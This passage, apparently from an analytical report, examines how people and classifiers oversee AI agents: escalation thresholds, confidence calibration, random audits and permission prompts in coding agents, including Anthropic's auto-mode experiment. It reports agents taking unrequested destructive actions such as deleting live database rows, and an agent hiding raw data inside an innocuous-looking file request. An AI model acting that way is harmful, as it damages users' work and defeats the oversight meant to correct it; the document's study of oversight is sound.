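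Suppose a coding agent issues 1,000 commands, 10 of which would each destroy data that costs $5,000 to restore. A reviewer with the clerk's error rates would stop six of the 10, saving $30,000. She would also stop about 10 harmless commands, at a cost of perhaps $5 each in delay. Her wages would be $1,000, at a minute per command and $60 an hour. The company would be about $29,000 better off, even though the number of errors would rise from 10 to 14.

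The shop may find the opposite, that the clerk reduces the number of errors but costs it money. Suppose its agent is wrong 5% of the time, always by paying a $45 refund that the customer doesn't deserve. The clerk stops 30 of these payments and saves $1,350. She also refuses nine or ten deserved refunds, so the total number of errors falls by about 20. But if each refusal loses a customer worth $200, the shop loses about $1,900, which is more than she saved.

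As with two automatic judges, designers can choose which kind of mistake becomes rarer. Requiring both the agent and the clerk to approve a refund reduces undeserved refunds but also blocks more deserved ones. Letting either issue a refund alone has the opposite effect. Organisation theorists call the first arrangement a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) notes that an investor may want above all to avoid bad approvals, while a cancer screening programme may accept many false alarms to miss fewer tumours. Designers can use a similar trade-off to decide which cases go to a person at all.

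### Why the reviewer's errors must differ from the model's

Suppose the agent gets 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and the clerk, deciding by herself, would get 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, she would decide correctly in about 45 of the 50 cases the agent gets wrong. But if both rely on a returns policy that the shop replaced in March, she may make all 50 of the agent's mistakes too, and would then approve every one. Her other 50 mistakes would fall on decisions the agent got right, so her review could only add errors.

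Even when her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, the reviewer also has to know when to defer. In the first case she disagrees with the agent 140 times; she is right 45 times and the agent is right 95 times. If she overrules it every time, the result contains 100 errors, as many as if she had worked without the agent.

People are not especially good at judging when to accept AI advice they disagree with. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, and people who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer 80% of the time. At those rates, the clerk would correct 36 of the agent's errors but overturn about 63 correct decisions, raising the total number of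 errors from 50 to about 77. She might defer more to this agent because it is more accurate than the AI in those datasets, which was right only 77% of the time.

In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people guided by a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time. They must therefore have replaced the model's correct verdict with a wrong one in at least 14 of every 100 cases. They did this even though they were told how accurate and how confident the model was.

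*Beyond AI advice* compares the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with a "hybrid confirmation tree". Here a person and the AI judge each case separately, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. Let h be the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the final accuracy is

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah.

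The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. With h = 90% and a = 95%, as in the shop, the result is 98.1%, or 19 errors in 1,000. The agent alone would make 50 errors, and each clerk alone would make 100.

In practice, people and AI make too many of the same errors to achieve such results. When the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, presumably because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The confirmation tree, in which the second person settles these disagreements, still beat AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the same procedure outperformed a majority vote of three people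 in six datasets but did worse than the AI alone in all six.

Shared evidence also makes agreement look like confirmation. Suppose a courier's system marks every parcel "delivered intact" unless the driver changes the setting. The agent reads this record and proposes refusing the refund. The clerk reads the same record and now seems to have two reasons to refuse, although both come from the default setting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect: people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know when both draw on the same evidence.

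Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured how closely the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models match those of humans. The correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on the results of social science experiments. Part of the higher figure probably reflects surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Byun and Wilder also prove that a person who is unsure how good an AI is can guarantee herself a benefit from it if its errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers. If the correlation is positive, the guarantee requires a more informative AI or a less accurate person, which is closer to a case for replacing her than for combining the two. Instructing the model to argue against the consensus lowered the correlations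 to 0.50 and −0.34, but most other instructions changed them little.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on knowledge, reading and detecting deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the participants 49.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers could therefore have improved on the model's accuracy by only 8.9 points. Choosing by stated confidence added 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from zero. The participants were not experts, who might have correctly answered more of the questions the model got wrong.

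The overlap was smaller where people and the model noticed different things. In one set of conversations with hidden agendas, people caught social manipulation while the model caught technical threats, and the people did slightly better overall. The shop can try to create such differences by giving the clerk something the agent lacks, such as a photograph of the lid or the customer's phone number, or by asking her to decide before she sees the agent's answer. It can also withhold the agent's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that a model was unsure about. Showing them the evidence the model had found, without its judgment, raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims the model had judged correctly and did not lower it on the others.

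### Better than the person, or better than both

Whether a person and an AI do better together depends on what they are compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and synergy when it beats both the person and the AI alone. They describe an earlier study that tested different tasks using the same screen and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, which is augmentation without synergy. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

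The meta-analysis pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. If unassisted people average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that assisted people average 65. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better.

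Most of those experiments used AI that did not generate text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a new analysis by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and almost entirely different studies. Its run of 26 October 2026 pooled 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), so if scores follow a bell curve, about 70% of assisted people would outscore the average unassisted person. But people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a g of 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This second comparison uses only 171 effects, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. The gap was 0.20 when the researchers excluded eight experiments with unusual results.

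People gained more from AI when the AI performed better than they did alone. That gain is not a reason to keep a reviewer, because a weak reviewer can do much better with a strong AI than alone and still make the AI's results worse. Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work this way, but it had only three such experiments. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which again differs from the 2024 analysis.

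These patterns are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The results also vary enormously, and more than 90% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular system. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing model from another company agreed with 90% of the first screening decisions and 83% of the later ones. The auditing model found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked.

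Averages also hide differences between people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this predicted little about misconduct before trial. The shop could likewise find that one clerk improves the agent's decisions and another makes them worse.

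Even people who know much less than the AI can sometimes improve on it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions with the help of AI teammates. Alone, the people got little more than a third right and a randomly chosen AI teammate got a little over half, but together they reached 81.7%. Choosing a correct AI answer whenever the team had one would have scored only about three quarters. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both of the AI answers on offer. Most of the gain came from people who dropped their own wrong answer for a correct one from an AI. By contrast, a clerk who can only accept or reject one proposed refund has no second answer to choose from.

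Most of the pooled experiments likewise studied people doing a task with help, rather than overseeing a system that would otherwise act alone. Some also measured speed or creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors. When a system helps a person do a task, the right comparison is often the person working alone, particularly where a person must decide anyway, as in a court or much of medicine. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), for example, found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking court rulings against defendants who had not responded, and 24% to 34% faster on most of the legal requirements. The refund agent can issue refunds without a clerk, so the shop needs to compare the clerk and agent working together against the agent alone.

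## Deciding which cases to send to a person

The shop can let the agent settle most refunds and escalate the rest, which means sending them to the clerk to decide. Even if reviewing the average refund would lose money, reviewing those the agent is likely to get wrong may be worth the cost, so the shop needs a rule for picking those cases.

### The escalation threshold

Let p be the probability that the agent's decision in a particular case is right, c the cost of a review, and w the cost of a wrong decision that nobody catches. If the agent acts by itself, the expected cost is (1 − p)w. If the case goes to a clerk who never errs, the cost is c, whatever the agent proposed. Escalation is cheaper when (1 − p)w exceeds c, or equivalently when

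p < 1 − c/w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a review costs the shop's British branch £2 and an uncaught error costs it £20, the threshold is 90%. When the agent has an 80% chance of being right about a refund, letting it act costs £4 on average. A perfect reviewer would save that £4 for £2, so the review is worthwhile. When the agent has a 95% chance of being right, the expected loss is only £1, so the branch does better to accept the risk.

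The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of a review. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. If it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 99%, and even an agent that is right 98% of the time should send every case to a person.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the opposite kind, each verdict needs its own threshold for review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) calculates these thresholds for a classifier (not a language model) that uses weather and flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The paper assumes that a missed warm day is 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm three times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" verdict should go to a person when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong,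 and a "too warm" verdict only when it has more than a 33% chance. The shop might likewise check refusals more readily than approvals, because a refusal can lose it a customer.

### Reviewers who miss errors

If the reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, a review removes that share of the expected loss. Escalation is then worthwhile when (1 − p)·d·w exceeds c, and the threshold falls to 1 − c/(d·w). On the refund with an 80% chance of being right, a clerk who catches 40% of errors saves £1.60 on average, which is less than the £2 she costs. Her threshold is 75%. A clerk who catches 10% or less is not worth calling for any case. At these costs, a manager who learns that reviewers miss many errors should send them fewer and riskier cases.

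This version still assumes that the clerk never turns a right decision into a wrong one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for both kinds of mistake with one number, q, the probability that a senior decision-maker gets a task right when a junior agent hands it over. At the end of the task, the threshold is q − c/w. With a senior who is right 95% of the time, the British branch's threshold would be 85%. The threshold is higher early in a task because handing over also saves the cost of the junior's remaining steps.

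Yu and colleagues prove that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases sent to review. Their rule sent 44% of days to review, and the model was already right on about 93% of those days. In simulations, a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%.

An organisation therefore has to measure how well its reviewers perform. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends separating four outcomes of a review: the person corrected an error, accepted an error, changed a correct output, or passed on a question she could not settle. Counting accepted errors takes extra work because someone else has to find them later.

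### Where the probability comes from

The simplest way to estimate p is to prompt the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This can be done with any model, but the rating is itself generated text and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

A program can also read the model's token probabilities. If the model gives its refund decision as a single token, "approve" or "decline", the program can use that token's probability as p. Many commercial providers do not reveal these probabilities, and a long answer does not express the decision in a single token.

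Another method is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. This multiplies the cost, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. The agent that always mishandles gift cards, for example, would appear certain because its ten wrong answers would agree.

The shop can also train a separate predictor on past cases for which it knows the right answer. The predictor uses some or all of these signals to estimate the probability that the agent is right. It may stop working when new cases differ from the old ones.

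### What poor calibration costs

An agent's estimates are calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases it marks as 80% certain, and likewise at every other level. Suppose the agent in the British branch overstates its chances by ten percentage points. It gives a refund a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 85%, and acts. The expected loss is £3, while a perfect review would have cost £2. If the agent instead understates its chances by ten points, it gives a refund an 85% chance when the true chance is 95%, and sends it to a person. The branch then pays £2 for a review to avoid an expected loss of £1. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the expected cost rises with the size of such a bias in either direction.

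The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Each model's score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, which scored 0.367. The score depends on both accuracy and calibration, so it does not measure either alone.

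A model's confidence estimates can put cases in a useful order even when they are badly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Predicting success on an unsolved conjecture is harder than judging an existing answer, so the size of the gap may not carry over to refunds. But a 90% threshold for refunds would still need well-calibrated estimates, while a clerk who reviews the 50 most doubtful cases each day needs only the order.

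### How models escalate when nobody sets the threshold

Many agents have no explicit threshold. The prompt tells the model to ask a person when it is unsure, and the model decides what counts as unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the result in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, and the two GPT-5 models were the small "nano" and "mini" versions.

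The main tasks came from records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each model made a prediction, then saw it again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In most runs the prompt also contained a hint with a known accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this accuracy to find the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

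The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. Values over 100% were extrapolated from a fitted line, and mean that the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint were always right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The smaller Qwen model had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, but in the GPT-5 family the smaller model had the higher threshold, at 91%. If a shop swapped one model for another, its clerk's queue could double or disappear even if the prompt stayed the same.

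DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by removing the hint and finding which hinted accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The estimate is indirect because it infers a belief from behaviour. The averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Overconfident models could still escalate often. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest implied accuracy, at 97%, but escalated most of the time.

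DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right confidence threshold for answering. They also let the models reason at greater length before answering. The table shows how often each model made the better choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
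| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped the Qwen model unless it could also reason about them. When the costs weren't stated, reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked best. The examples showed the model how to read its accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The fine-tuned Qwen model chose correctly in nearly every case, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy figure it had made up. Training had taught it the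 threshold rule but not how likely it was to be right, which a refund agent in the field would have to judge for itself because it gets no hint.

### A trained predictor in content moderation

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) used a separate predictor to decide which cases to send to a person. Language models classified posts and videos as breaking a content policy or not, but could also answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the policy did not settle the question. A simple regression model then used the token probabilities, the stated confidence and the use of those two extra options to estimate whether each answer was right. Answers that scored below a threshold went to a human moderator. The shop could add the same two options to separate cases that need a clerk, such as those with a missing photograph, from gaps in the refund policy, which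 need a change to the policy.

On a text dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, the best simple rule used the gap between the two most probable tokens and escalated 331 of about 900 answers. The predictor escalated 148, and Bachar and colleagues report that it cut the cost by 71%, from $132 to $38. Their formula exaggerates the saving because it charges for every missed error and also subtracts the value of every caught one. Their totals imply that both methods caught about 100 of the 150 errors. Without the subtraction, the cost is about $219 for the simple rule and $123 for the predictor, compared with $127 for no review.

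The predictor therefore saved more than half of the reviews, but it barely beat trusting the model. This is because Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review cost 64% as much as an error, so by the basic rule a case was worth escalating only if the model had less than a 36% chance of being right. The same predictor would be worth far more where errors cost ten or a hundred times as much as a review. Bachar and colleagues also assumed perfect moderators, who would be hard to find for borderline hate speech.

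The results on videos were mixed. The predictor reduced escalations for several models, but for some of the Qwen and Llama models it cost as much as the simple rule. Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' confidence without improving calibration, so the researchers left it out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that reasoning helped, but mainly when the model was also given costs and an accuracy figure.

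Extra signals do not always lead to better decisions. On the river data, a predictor using six kinds of signal ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did, yet decisions based on it led to greater losses, equivalent to 0.567 of a review per day rather than 0.416. The predictor had to recognise risks of around 1% and had only 1,195 examples to learn from.

### When there are only so many reviews

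The threshold rule assumes that the shop can get any number of reviews at the same cost per review. If 200 cases fall below the threshold each day and the clerk has time for 50, she has to skip some that are worth reviewing. Yu and colleagues show that the total cost is lowest if she reviews the cases with the largest expected saving, (1 − p)·d·w − c. These aren't always the riskiest cases, because the cost of an error and her chance of catching it can both vary between cases.

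A clerk at the British branch has two refund decisions to review. In one, the customer says that his kettle "sounds wrong". The agent has a 50% chance of being right, but the clerk has no more information than the agent and would catch only 20% of errors, so her review saves an average of £2 (0.5 × 0.2 × £20). In the other, the customer has attached a photograph of the lid. The agent has an 80% chance of being right, and the clerk would catch 90% of errors by looking at the photograph, so her review saves an average of £3.60 (0.2 × 0.9 × £20). She should review the case with the photograph first, although the other decision is far more likely to be wrong.

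Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two ways of choosing which answers a person should review. They used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. A reviewer could check only 144 of them. One queue ranked the answers by estimated risk alone. The other multiplied the risk by the severity of the suspected error and by a score for how easily the evidence would support a correction. Almost all the answers in both queues were wrong, so the queues were equally good by the usual measure. But the source material contained a definite correction for only about 43 of the errors in the risk queue, compared with 102 in the other.

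But the share of error left unreviewed, weighted by severity, rose from 55% to 67%, because some of the worst errors, such as conclusions that the evidence did not support, were also hard to correct. Park and colleagues gave no credit for withholding a bad answer, which a reviewer can do even when she cannot correct it. They also set the scores by hand, and when they raised the inputs to the correction score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the order of the queue can matter but not how much it would matter with real clerks.

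### Confident errors and changed conditions

A confidence threshold cannot catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how common these errors are when recent models judge which of two answers is better. GPT-6 had a confidence of 90% or more in 41% of its errors on a benchmark of ordinary preferences and in 25% on a benchmark of harder questions. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 53% and 68%. Such errors were rare among all confident verdicts (GPT-6 was wrong in 3.5% of its confident verdicts on the first benchmark and 2.0% on the second), but a 90% threshold would have sent none of them to a person.

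Li and colleagues mainly studied JEV, a cheap judge that passes uncertain cases to GPT-6, a stronger model. The threshold works the same way as it does when cases go to a person. With a confidence threshold of 90%, JEV escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs, and those pairs contained 85% of its errors. The combination was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price. Confidence was a worse guide to correctness when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one. When JEV and two GPT models had to detect false statements in general prose with no reference to check against, they were right little more than half the time, although their average confidence was 91% to 96%.

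A threshold that suits one kind of work may not suit another. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, JEV had to escalate 0% of cases on one benchmark, 11% on another and 90% on a third. Li and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the threshold on about 100 labelled cases from the actual workload, and accepting it only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy is tolerable. This procedure cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

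Conditions can also change after someone has set the threshold. When Yu and colleagues moved their classifier to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet a rule based on its confidence escalated only 8% to 36% of them. They also tested a check that compares each new case with the training data and escalates anything unfamiliar. It escalated every day at every station, which was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. Such a check would also miss a change that doesn't affect the inputs. If the shop shortens its return window from 60 days to 30 and nobody updates the agent's prompt, the complaints will look the same, but many of the agent's decisions will be wrong.

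### Random checks of the cases nobody reviewed

The shop learns from the clerk's corrections only about cases the agent flagged as doubtful. To find errors the agent made with high confidence, someone has to check a random sample of the refunds that went through without review. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a similar check on data a model had extracted from clinical trial plans. Experts reviewed the 40 items with the lowest confidence and 24 random items from the rest. They agreed with the model on 35 of the 40 and on all 24.

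The perfect score does not rule out a substantial error rate. If the model were wrong on 11% of the remaining items, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 6% of the time. Lonkar notes that zero observed errors never imply zero risk. As a rule of thumb, after n checks without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean checks.

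Small weekly samples therefore have to be combined over time. Suppose the agent settles 800 refunds a week by itself and gets 2% of them wrong. A 5% sample contains 40 refunds and has a 45% chance of containing no errors. Ten weeks of samples will contain about eight errors, enough for a rough estimate. A manager who checks the running total every week and reacts to the first bad one will raise false alarms, unless the statistical method allows for repeated looks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such a method by combining model judges' scores with random human checks. In its tests, the estimates stayed valid even when the judges were biased or shared most of their errors, because validity depends on the random selection and not on the judges. Poor judges only increase the number of human checks needed.

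The sample should also cover each kind of case. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that extracts facts about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. An auditing procedure that identified the weak categories and sampled them more heavily needed fewer checks to show that the system fell short. The shop could likewise sample gift-card cases more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

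The person who checks the sample misses errors too. If she catches 60% of them, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1.2%. To correct for this, the shop has to divide the measured rate by her catch rate, which it can estimate by planting errors in the sample and counting how many she finds.

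## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Escalation depends on an estimate of which cases are doubtful. An older, simpler arrangement, long the default in coding agents, needs no such estimate because the user must approve nearly every action that could change something. The program around the agent holds each command or file edit until the user allows or refuses it. The user sees all of these actions but may not notice which ones matter.

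### What a permission prompt shows and what approval releases

Suppose the kettle shop's web developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug on the refund page. The agent reads files without needing permission, and later proposes to run the site's tests with the command "npm test". The program checks this command against the developer's rules, finds none that applies, and shows a permission prompt.

In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and the question of whether to proceed. The developer has four options. "Yes" allows the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule that allows similar commands in every later session on that project. The third option approves the command and switches to auto mode. "No" stops the agent unless the developer types a comment, in which case the agent receives the comment as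 the reason for the refusal and continues working.

An approval prompt often doesn't show everything the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper analyses. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking them first, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports fall into both groups). According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in products on the market are a single-line raw command, the least informative form it found.

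A prompt also shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct, the file name is unremarkable, and nothing in the request shows that the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file.

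Hossain and colleagues had 20 volunteers judge an agent's requests through a conventional prompt that briefly described the action. Half of the requests broke a limit that the user had set, and two-thirds of those violations could be recognized only from the agent's earlier steps. The volunteers approved 66 of the 120 forbidden requests (55%) and 110 of the 120 legitimate ones (92%). Many of the wrong approvals may not have been careless, because the prompt left out information the volunteers needed. The median decision took 16 seconds. At that pace, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on them.

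### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the prompt did contain the necessary information. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier.

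The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
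| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding the classifier to a human reviewer raises the catch rate by 76 percentage points, while adding the human to the classifier raises it by about half a point. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They stopped six, perhaps because the commands that the classifier allowed also looked less alarming to people. If the sessions averaged 30 prompts, the testers answered more than 5,000 prompts for each dangerous command that they alone caught.

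People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure, since about five in six testers approved the command even when it came early. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show it. If the timing was not random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

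The published results also omit the testers' false-alarm rate. Someone who refused every seventh prompt without reading any would also have blocked about 14% of the dangerous commands.

### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval could not destroy their work. The shop's developer knows which database holds the real orders, and she would have to explain its loss to her employer. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Higher stakes alone would probably not be enough for developers working on their own projects to match the classifier, because they would have to refuse dangerous commands about six and a half times as often as the testers did.

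The type of command matters more. A clearly dangerous command tests only whether people read the prompt, not whether they can tell if an action fits what they asked for. Ji and colleagues' tests showed that this judgment is the classifier's weak point. A developer who asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" may know at a glance which jobs belong to her colleagues, but Anthropic's comparison would not have given her a chance to use that knowledge.

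Anthropic also sells the product, and auto mode lets customers get more work out of it. By Anthropic's own count, business customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more pull requests. An independent replication would therefore be valuable. Anthropic does not claim that the classifier is better than a careful person. When it introduced auto mode in March, it called the feature "arguably a regression" for anyone who was already approving every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the classifier catches far more of the obvious dangers than people do when they click through prompts in the ordinary way.

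### What the usage records add

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, a figure it had put at 93% in March. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests deserve a refusal. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so users who approve 97% are refusing too many. They may also be refusing the wrong ones. One group of users might refuse 90 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, while another refuses 14 harmful requests and 286 harmless ones. Both groups approve 97%, but the first catches more than six times as many harmful requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they approve permission prompts reflexively, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

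Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't think the prompts are worth answering. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs any program the agent gives it. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In these cases, the agent takes most actions without anyone approving them individually.

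Anthropic also compared the harm done in the two modes, using sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. All came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

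Unlike the experiment, this comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the difference. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may differ in experience, tasks and access to systems. Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from broad permission rules rather than careless approvals. A user who allows all Python programs never sees a prompt for a destructive one, whereas auto mode suspends such rules. A model assigned the grades, and Anthropic does not report how well they agreed with human judgments.

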